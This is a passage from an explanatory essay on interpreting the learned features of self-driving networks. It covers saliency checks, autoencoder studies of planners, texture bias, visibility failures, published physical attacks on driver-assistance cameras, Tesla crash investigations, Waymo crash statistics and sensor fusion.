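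Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two problems with using the checks to rank methods. The first is that a method that produces pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noise maps have nothing in common. The second is that randomising the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no later layer can use it, so an accurate map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation, but the checks count that similarity against the method. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop predicted the effect better than gradient maps did.

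These arguments do not justify a method that ignores the network, and neither reply defends one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a map can pass and still be useless for the task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the shortcomings of randomisation and uses it as one diagnostic among others. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the checks to networks that both locate and name objects.

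PilotNet's method wasn't among those tested in 2018, but part of the result applies to it because its formula uses only the convolutional layers. Replacing all the weights in the three fully connected layers with random numbers would make the car steer nonsensically but leave the heat map unchanged. The evidence that the highlighted regions affect the steering therefore comes from the shift test.

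### Looking for features in newer driving networks

Few researchers have looked inside driving networks with the newer methods. Two 2026 papers that use sparse autoencoders, published three months apart, each describe their approach as, to the researchers' knowledge, the first of its kind. A third 2026 paper, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, cites a 2025 study that had already used autoencoders to interpret and control a car's motion.

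That paper uses linear probes to examine what a driving network predicts about surrounding vehicles, and relates errors in those predictions to the network's planning. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's responses that researchers train to estimate a chosen property, such as another car's future position. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) applies probes throughout small models that process both images and text. As in the experiment with nested sums, a network may not use the information that a probe can read from it.

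In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a planner they had built. A vision transformer with fixed weights processes the image from one front camera, and a small convolutional network adapts its output. A second transformer then adds image information to a list of 384 numbers that initially contains only the route command (left, right or straight) and the car's recent motion. The planner uses this list to produce 50 possible paths and picks one.

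The researchers trained autoencoders on the list and grouped features that tended to be active together. The most active group matched the route command in 98.3% of scenes. The command was one of the list's inputs, which makes this match less impressive.

To measure how much the features depended on the camera image, the researchers combined 9,000 images with different commands and motions. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the command and motion alone.

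Changing a green traffic light to red in an image strongly affected a small set of features, and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. Individual features were then strengthened directly to test whether a feature that responded to such an edit also affected braking in the expected direction. It did in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. Many features that respond to a red light or a pedestrian evidently have little effect on braking, at least on their own.

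Motzkus and Bernhard studied two existing research planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS gives each possible path separate scores for criteria such as progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. The researchers trained an autoencoder on the layer just before the scores and labelled each feature using the scenes that activated it most strongly. Several features responded to a vehicle ahead and differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Another responded to yellow road markings at left turns.

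To connect features to scores, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced a feature's value with its average and measured how each score changed. The features for a vehicle ahead affected every score, including the one for traffic lights. They think this is because a close vehicle ahead often means that the car is near a junction. If so, the network had learned to use the vehicle as a cue for traffic lights, and this cue could fail when the vehicle runs a red light.

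They then switched off three features that seemed to harm several scores. The benchmark calculates these results from the chosen paths, independently of the network's own scores:

| Measure | With autoencoder | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No collisions at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
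| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Inserting the autoencoder lowered the network's overall score from 0.524, but altering the three features raised it above that original score. The altered network drove more cautiously and made less progress. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the features for their effects on the scores, so the repair didn't require knowing what in the street activated them.

In the study of the iPad planner, removing the rear camera's image didn't change the features at all, so the planner had apparently learned to ignore that camera.

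Both autoencoder studies examined the part of the network just before it selects a path. A feature there can show that the network has detected a vehicle ahead, but not whether the detection relied on the outline, the wheels or the strip of shadow. Determining this would require tracing the feature back through the vision layers, as the Circuits group did for unit 345, and neither study did so.

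## Boundary errors in experiments and on the road

A high score doesn't show which cues a network uses, so researchers make images in which the cues disagree.

### Shape and texture

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which an object's shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant. People still see a cat. ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, assigned 63.9% probability to "Indian elephant", 26.4% to "indri" (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to "black swan", leaving almost nothing for cats.

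Over a large set of such images, the researchers counted how often an answer matched the shape and how often it matched the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of about 96%, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. Another ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%.

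The two networks perform the same operations in the same order and differ only in their weights, so an engineer who knew the operations could not have predicted which one would call the cat an elephant. The researchers found out by running both networks on test images.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) traced much of the bias to how researchers prepare training photographs. Networks often train on random crops, and a small crop may show fur but not the whole animal. Training on larger crops, with altered colours and added blur and noise, produced networks that usually relied on shape. Changing the network's design made less difference.

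Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that ordinary networks depend mainly on texture. They object to tests that force a choice between two cues, because a network that gives 51% to the elephant (texture) and 49% to the cat (shape) counts as choosing texture even though it used both cues almost equally.

Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how well people and networks classified images without it. Suppose a network names 80% of intact photographs correctly, 70% without texture and 30% without local shape. It depends far more on local shape than on texture, regardless of how it classifies a cat with elephant skin. They found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, which would include pieces of outline such as an ear or a paw. Modern training methods and newer designs,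 including ConvNeXt and vision transformers, reduced this reliance considerably. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for remote sensing relied more on texture.

Both results can be correct. Repainting a cat with elephant skin adds a false texture, but it also damages the local outlines by covering the ears and paws with wrinkles. A network that depends on local outlines might therefore also classify the cat as an elephant. Neither result suggests that an ordinary convolutional network recognises a cat by its whole outline, as a person can. Researchers are still working on how to measure and increase shape bias, as in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026).

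The difference would matter for the pale lorry. Its smooth side has almost no texture, so a network that depended on texture would get little information from it, while one that depended on local shape could still use the wheels and the corners of the trailer. But these experiments tested how networks classify objects, so they don't show which cue a particular car's network uses to find a boundary.

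### Fog, glare and low contrast

Fog scatters an object's light away from the camera and scatters daylight towards it. A standard formula for the brightness at a pixel is

brightness = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the brightness without fog, A the brightness of the fog itself, d the distance and β the density of the fog. In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, β is about 0.015 per metre, so at 100 metres t is about 0.22. If the fog is as bright as the sky was, the difference between the lorry and the sky shrinks from ten levels to about two, and the Sobel filter's response falls from 40 to 9. Its response to the edge between the black tyre and the road is still almost 100.

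Glare can erase the difference in brightness between the sky and the lorry. If the sky is at 200 and the lorry at 210, stray sunlight that adds 40 levels to both leaves them 10 levels apart. If it adds 60, the camera records both as 255, the top of its scale, and the network can't recover the difference from that image, whatever its weights.

If a filter moves across pixels that all have the same value, it gives the same response at every position, so the network can't find the boundary from those pixels. Losing only part of the contrast can also reduce a unit's output to zero. For example, a unit with a weighted sum of 40 and a bias of −20 outputs 20, but if the contrast halves, the weighted sum falls to 20 and the output to zero. We can't tell from these operations alone whether the network will find the lorry from its wheels instead.

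In 2019, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues measured such losses for networks that locate objects. They damaged street scenes from Cityscapes and images from other collections in 15 ways, including adding artificial fog and snow and reducing contrast. On average, the networks kept only 30% to 60% of their original scores. Adding repainted images to the training data made them considerably more robust. The tests did not include sun glare, and the artificial fog did not hide distant objects more than near ones, as real fog does. The averages therefore show that driving perception can be fragile, but not how often a car would miss a lorry in fog.

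### Stickers, markings and projections

Some researchers have altered physical objects instead of digital images. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A network classified it as a different sign in 84.8% of the frames. They had trained that network themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence about commercial systems.

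Two later studies did test commercial systems. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab placed a few small stickers on the road surface. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, steered towards the oncoming lane, apparently following the stickers as a lane line. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues projected flat images of people onto the road and briefly displayed road signs on a digital billboard. Driver assistance systems from Tesla and Mobileye reacted to some of these images as if they were real.

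Someone who has a network's weights can calculate how changing each pixel would shift the output, using the same calculus as feature visualisation. This makes it easier to search for a misleading pattern, even without knowing what the units respond to. But having the weights doesn't let an engineer predict which harmless-looking marks on a real road will mislead the network. Even a small mark may matter, since the responses of InceptionV1's curve detectors could jump after a barely visible change.

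The errors that projected images cause are partly predictable from optics, because a projected person can send nearly the same light to a camera as a real one. A network that processes each object in isolation therefore has little information to tell them apart. Nassi and colleagues detected the projections by using additional networks to check an object's brightness, surface, surroundings and apparent depth.

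### Four possible causes of a crash

In these experiments, the researchers knew what they had changed. After a crash, an investigator has to work backwards from the result. If a car has driven into a lorry, there are four main possibilities, and more than one can be true:

| Cause | Records that could establish it |
|---|---|
| The camera received too little contrast | The original frames, with the pixel values on both sides of the outline |
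| The network misread a usable image | The same frames and the network's output for each |
| Later software chose badly | The network's output and the planned path, speed and braking |
| The driver erred | Steering and pedal data, the warnings given and what the driver was doing |

Only the second cause is clearly an error in learned features. If the network gives the lorry a 40% chance of being an obstacle, and the planning software brakes only above 50%, an engineer could reasonably blame either the network's low estimate or the planner's high threshold. In an end-to-end system, the second and third causes can be impossible to separate.

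### Williston, Florida, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a lorry turned across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. According to Overdrive's *DOT report on fatal 2016 Tesla crash with tractor-trailer*, Tesla said the white trailer had disappeared against the bright sky. The trailer corresponds to the pale lorry in the street scene, and Tesla's explanation corresponds to the first cause, too little contrast.

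There is little official evidence for that explanation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the weather was clear and the sun was high behind the car. A witness who had been driving behind the lorry said that sun glare was not a problem, but this witness was facing the opposite way from the car. Investigators recovered images from the car's camera, but they came from an earlier, unrelated event, so the NTSB could not use them to check how much the trailer stood out.

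The board concluded that the control system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" crossing its path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, described the automatic braking in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). The camera's classifier relied on a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles, and the side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that set. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the system braked only if the camera and the radar agreed.

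This suggests that the system might have failed even with a dark lorry. NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track with a realistic artificial vehicle. Both cars avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively when the target crossed their path. None of the dozen manufacturers the agency asked had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. NHTSA found no defect, because the system wasn't designed to handle this type of crash.

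Even a perfect outline of the trailer from the camera might not have been enough, because the radar also had to detect a target. Low contrast may have contributed, but the known limits of the design can explain the failure without it. No one could have predicted the crash from knowing that the camera's software multiplied and added pixel values, but knowing that its examples showed vehicles from behind would at least have given engineers a reason to test it with the side of a trailer.

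The driver had time to react. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at 74 mph (about 33 metres per second), and hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in just under five seconds and about 78 metres. Nobody braked, and the driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruising speed almost two minutes before the crash. Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car had detected hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

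The board gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, together with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for so long. Its findings do not establish that the sky hid the trailer in this crash, the best-known one involving a pale lorry.

### Tesla's software in poor visibility

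The main current US investigation of camera-based driving concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is newer than Autopilot but still requires the driver to watch the road. NHTSA opened engineering analysis EA26002 on 18 March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

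An engineering analysis is a more detailed stage of an investigation that follows a preliminary evaluation, not a finding that the cars are defective. NHTSA is asking specifically whether FSD can detect that glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD gave this warning only immediately before the crash or not at all. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA identified additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

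That finding fits at least two of the four causes. Dust may have hidden the vehicle so thoroughly that no camera-based network could have found it, or the vehicle may have been faint but still detectable. The software meant to detect poor visibility also failed to do so in time, so the driver was relying on a system that had neither detected the vehicle nor given a timely warning.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, NHTSA asks for data that could help distinguish between these possibilities. The 24 requests include the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object and the greatest distance at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. If FSD could detect an object at 150 metres in fog but classify it only at 40, the image would contain usable information that the software had trouble interpreting. NHTSA also requests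 crash videos and records of the car's planned path.

NHTSA also asks how many of the images used to train the software that detects poor visibility showed fog, glare and airborne dust, how often the software was right or wrong, and what threshold triggered a warning. This safeguard evidently depends on its training too, so an engineer can't assume it will recognise every kind of obscured view. The agency also wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

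One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of vision alone. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. The document's contents are not public, and its title is not evidence of what its analysis found.

Tesla says publicly that its cameras can handle such conditions. In an April 2025 earnings call, it said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation caused by glare, as NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records in the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has described the technique as using the sensor's raw readings without the usual image processing. Using raw readings could preserve a difference that processing would have erased by clipping values to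 255, but not one lost because the sensor itself was saturated. The July letter also quotes Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", but notes that Tesla's website tells drivers to supervise the system actively.

Musk also argues that conflicting data from several kinds of sensor can make a car less safe, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026). The nine crashes don't show whether he is right, because there is no comparison with similar cars that had radar in the same conditions.

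In an analysis it gave NHTSA, Tesla found that an update to the software for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes are therefore not a reliable basis for calculating a crash rate.

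Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA (2026) granted a partial extension, with the answer about false braking due on 23 September. The investigation still appeared to be open on 5 December, when 试驾备忘录 published an AI-generated article on it. NHTSA had not announced a recall or a final finding.

### Braking when nothing is there

A system can also detect an obstacle that doesn't exist. In 2022, NHTSA began investigating reports that Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars slowed suddenly on open roads, a problem drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation*, dated 29 June 2026, closed this investigation of 695,000 vehicles without requiring any action. The agency announced the decision on 2 July, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

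Typically, a car travelling at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, but identified no collisions. Reports had also become rare, with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency judged the demonstrated hazard to be low.

Many complaints described sunny weather with shadows on the road. They are consistent with the network mistaking the edge of a shadow for an object boundary, the same error as in the street scene, but shadows are common whenever the sun is out. If 70% of the braking incidents and 70% of ordinary highway driving took place in sun and shadow, the braking would be no more likely in those conditions than in others. NHTSA does not report how the two shares compare.

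The agency found that some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Radar might previously have shown that the road ahead was clear. But Tesla could also have altered its planning software because of the change, so the timing isn't enough to tell whether the network misread the scene or the planning software was too cautious. Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected braking. They seemed to work, but the original cause is still unclear because raising a threshold can hide a perception error without correcting it.

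Such a change may also increase missed detections. As with the Sobel filter, a threshold high enough to filter out a shadow can also filter out a pale lorry. In its July letter, NHTSA requests details of every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, including any effect on missed detections. Tesla obtained the extension to September for this question.

A sudden stop can be dangerous, although this investigation identified no collisions. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two deaths in crashes where Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from the public records. The cars might have braked for something that wasn't there, or stopped because of an unresponsive driver or a mechanical fault.

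### Katy, Texas, 2026

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* adds that the driver claimed to have passed out while using Autopilot. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports that local authorities also said at first that driver assistance had been engaged.

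The street ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right, but the car went straight on, partly across a driveway. This layout made it seem plausible that the network had missed the boundary between the road and the driveway.

NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released on 15 July, confirms from the car's data that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a road with a 30 mph speed limit. These findings do not indicate that the system missed a boundary.

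The NTSB said that its information was preliminary and that it was still determining the probable cause, although The Next Web reported that the board had found the driver, not FSD, to be the cause. The pedal data show that the driver's pedal press overrode the software, but not why the driver pressed the pedal or whether anything the car did beforehand played a part.

### What the public records can show

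In the Katy crash, a recorded pedal position of 100% ruled out the simplest explanation involving the software. Pedal position has a fixed meaning, so that reading shows the pedal was fully pressed. Crash records contain no comparable number to show that a network depended on the strip of shadow under a vehicle.

The public often doesn't see the full record, so investigators may know considerably more than the public documents show. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found that redactions in federal records limited what outsiders could learn about those crashes. Tesla's response to one set of NHTSA's questions in the visibility investigation has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asks the agency to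 withhold marked information about eight incidents.

Crash counts don't establish whether a network's features contributed to a crash. Since 2016, NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use, with about two dozen deaths reported, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. The Katy crash is among those under investigation, and so far no evidence links it to a network's features.

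The Williston crash has the closest thing to a public explanation of what a vision system had failed to learn, because NHTSA described the images used to train the camera's classifier. But that evidence covers only the training examples and the behaviour of the whole system, and no public document traces the failure to particular units in the network. For the newer crashes in poor visibility, the public can find out that FSD failed to track a vehicle, but not whether the frames contained enough contrast for a better network to detect it.

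An investigator with the original frames and the exact software version could test this directly. If increasing the contrast made the vehicle appear in the network's output, weak contrast would be part of the explanation. If people could see the vehicle clearly in the unaltered frame and the network still missed it, the fault would lie in the network. Removing the wheels and the shadow separately could then show which cue its output had depended on. For a system like Williston's, the investigator would also have to replay the radar data, because a correct camera output alone would not have applied the brakes.

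## Whether road safety requires understanding the features

With the right records, an investigator can work out after a crash which cue a network depended on. An engineer who already knew the cue could have tested the car without it before anyone was hurt. This thought leads to an argument that road safety depends on understanding learned features:

1. Cars meet conditions that their tests did not include.
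2. What a car does in those conditions depends on the features its networks have learned.
3. Most of those features are unknown.
4. So engineers cannot foresee some failures by inspecting the networks.
5. So a safety case without this knowledge is incomplete.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a certain use.

The premises are well supported. For example, PilotNet was trained in rainy weather and drove worse once the rain stopped. A car's behaviour in new conditions also depends on its sensors and planning software, but the network's features matter whenever it makes an error on a usable camera image.

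The last step is weak because engineers who can't foresee a failure by inspection might still find it by testing. For example, they could test the network on a thousand images of lorries under overcast skies without knowing whether any unit responds to the strip of shadow. The safety case is incomplete only if no other evidence covers the failures that inspection would have revealed.

### Can mileage replace insight?

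If a car has driven far enough without killing anyone, it may not matter how it detects lorries. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated in 2016 how far is enough. They worked at RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. If R is the probability that a car completes one mile without a fatal failure, the probability of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. To show with confidence C that a car is at least as reliable as R, it has to drive

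n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

miles without a fatal failure. With C = 0.95 and R = 1 − 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million. Over that distance, a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would cause three deaths on average, and would have a 5% chance of causing none. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Americans together drive that far in about 50 minutes.

The figure is a minimum because it assumes that no one dies during the test. Extending the formula to allow for one death raises it to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million miles without one would show that a car matches the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish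 the death rate before a car goes on sale.

At the time, Google's self-driving cars had covered 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't answer their question, because Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and the national death rate includes motorways and country roads, where the risks are different.

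A fairer method compares Waymo's cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) did this for 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, the latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites. Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles. The totals in the first two rows below follow from its published differences:

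| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection, with injury | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear collision, with injury | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Intersection collisions are the type most similar to the Williston crash, in which a lorry turned across the car's path.

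Some of the difference depends on how Waymo calculates the human rate. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers. In other research, Waymo compares its software with a sober, attentive driver, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

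This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers where they operate, but much weaker evidence about what their networks have learned. The cars also have lidar and radar, so a camera network could regularly miss pale lorries without affecting the crash record. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers have little snow, so it doesn't show how safely the cars would drive in a snowy city.

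### What a software update does to the evidence

Waymo's cars drove their miles on a series of software releases. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so strictly speaking a new version has not driven any of those miles.

Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles between updates and nobody dies. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, which is almost 14 times the human rate. Injury crashes are more common, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers would have about 75 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars about 13. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the increase in injury crashes would soon be clear.

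A rare, deadly flaw might not show up in the fleet's 20 million miles. Suppose the update makes the network depend on the strip of shadow under vehicles, and the car now kills someone once every 50 million miles, when a pale lorry crosses its path in haze. That adds two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate from all causes. Yet the fleet would have a 67% chance of driving its 20 million miles without such a crash.

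Waymo approves each software release by testing it against its own criteria, backed by a safety case, rather than by relying on mileage. It then uses the crash record to check that this process works. The record is therefore evidence of how well Waymo approves software, and a long run of safe releases is a good reason to expect the next one to be safe. That reason is weaker if the next release contains a new type of network. Showing that the new network relied on the same features as the old one would strengthen the argument for applying the earlier evidence to it.

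### Trust without transparency

Many philosophers accept reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can explain the process. Similarly, doctors often rely on treatments before anyone can explain how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it acts on the body.

According to Creel, Humphreys took a similar position on scientific computing. He thought that when scientists can't make a model transparent, they should stop insisting on transparency and improve the model by trial and error, treating it as a black box. Creel agrees that a record of success matters, but argues that transparency helps people notice when a system does something its designers didn't want. Transparency is especially useful when people can check a result only by more computing.

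In driving, unlike in climate modelling, a person can look at a photograph and see whether it contains a lorry. Testers can therefore catch many errors without understanding the network, but only in scenes they have recorded or thought to simulate.

A network may also be reliable in Phoenix but unreliable in a snowstorm, and its record in Phoenix doesn't show which conditions would make it unreliable. An engineer who knew that it relied on the shadow under vehicles could predict trouble under overcast skies, even if the test cars had driven only in the desert.

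Refusing to use a reliable system until someone can explain it can also cause harm. Creel mentions that doctors often distrust diagnostic software that gives no reasons, even when it reduces errors. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the 271.3 million miles its cars drove. Waiting to understand such a system is justified only if that understanding would prevent a lot of harm.

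### Can other sensors cover camera errors?

Lidar works out distance from the time each laser pulse takes to return:

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. A pulse that returns after 333 nanoseconds has hit something 50 metres away.

This solves both problems in the street scene. Pulses aimed at the pale lorry come back, and pulses aimed just above its roof don't, so the boundary is clear even if the paint and the sky are equally bright. At the edge of the tree's shadow, the distance changes smoothly because the road is continuous, so there is no false boundary.

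Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and dust much better than light does. It measures distance, and also how fast an object is approaching, because motion towards the sensor raises the frequency of the echo. But it locates edges less precisely than a camera or lidar. It also has difficulty distinguishing a lorry crossing at a right angle from stationary objects. The lorry's own motion takes it neither towards nor away from the car, so its echo has almost the same frequency as one from a bridge or a road sign. Designers of older systems often filtered out such echoes to prevent false braking.

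How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the two. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one lorry in 100, and their errors are unrelated. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses only the lorries that both sensors miss, or one in 10,000. If both sensors have to agree, the car misses about one in 50, twice as many as with one sensor, though it also has far fewer false alarms. The Tesla in the Williston crash was designed to brake only if its camera and radar agreed.

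The two sensors' errors are also likely to be related. Dense fog scatters laser light as well as daylight, and mud can cover both sensors. If one lorry in 1,000 appears in conditions that defeat both, a car that brakes on either signal will miss about 11 lorries in 10,000 instead of one. Shared failures then account for nearly all the misses, so improving either sensor in clear air would hardly help.

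A network usually interprets the lidar's measurements too, and its features may be as obscure as a camera network's. Some shared failures come from training. When one network combines all the sensors, as Waymo's encoder does, it learns from examples how much weight to give each one. If the camera was nearly always right in those examples, the network might ignore a lidar signal that contradicts it. Engineers can test for this by blanking out the camera images in recordings and checking whether the network still finds the lorry.

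Cameras also supply information that lidar and radar can't, such as whether a traffic light is red or green. If a camera network gets the colour wrong, those sensors can't correct it.

A car that has only cameras can compare several views and successive frames. When the car is moving, nearby objects shift across the image faster than distant ones, which can reveal the lorry's outline if enough of it is visible. But haze or low sun can affect every camera that faces the same way. The argument for understanding the features is therefore stronger for a camera-only car than for one with lidar, because the car has to find the lorry using learned features, without another kind of sensor to help.

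A driver supervising an assistance system can also fail at the same time as the camera. The same glare may affect both, or the driver may stop paying attention because the system works nearly all the time.

### Human drivers are opaque too

Nobody knows in detail how a driver recognises a lorry. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the human brain as "mostly a black box". People get driving licences even though nobody can explain their perception, so it may seem unfair to require an explanation of a network's.

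People know a lot about when human drivers fail. Kalra and Paddock cite official figures that human error causes more than 90% of US crashes, and that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Because these figures describe the conditions in which drivers fail, lawmakers can ban drunk driving without knowing what alcohol does to the cells that respond to edges.

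Engineers could regulate a network in the same way, by finding the conditions in which it fails and keeping it out of them. The conditions in which a system is supposed to work are called its operational design domain. A driverless taxi, for example, might be limited to certain streets in clear weather.

The evidence about people is a good reason to doubt that safety always requires knowledge of features, but it doesn't transfer to networks. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year with much the same kind of eyes and brains, so most conditions that confuse drivers have already come up many times. Some conditions that confuse a network would never occur to a person listing possible problems. For example, new fences beside a road stopped PilotNet from keeping in lane, though few people would expect them to have this effect on a human driver.

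The driving test is also designed for human candidates. It takes less than an hour, and an examiner who sees someone stop for a lorry in sunshine doesn't need to repeat the test under cloud, because experience with other people justifies assuming that the candidate would stop then too. A network that passed the same test might have relied on the lorry's strip of shadow, in which case it might not stop under cloud.

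A flaw in a network can also endanger far more people than one driver's poor eyesight, because the same network may run in millions of cars. But a company can correct all of those cars with one update, whereas each new driver has to learn separately.

A network is also easier to study than a brain. Engineers can show it the same frame a thousand times, erase the lorry's wheels from the image or switch off a unit. They couldn't run such an experiment on a driver after a crash. A company therefore can't use the comparison with people to excuse making no attempt to find out what its network relies on.

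Liability partly makes up for our not understanding how human drivers see. A court can decide whether a driver was speeding or looking at a phone without knowing how the driver's brain detects outlines. Drivers can lose their licences, and their insurers pay the victims. When nobody is driving, more of the responsibility falls on the companies that make and run the car. This gives them a reason to look for failures, but they still have to work out where to look.

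### What the rules ask for

Three voluntary standards deal with this problem directly. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. It classifies driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. It requires the manufacturer to reduce the risk in known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A pale lorry against a hazy sky becomes a known hazard once someone has thought of it, and understanding the network's features would be one way to think of it sooner.

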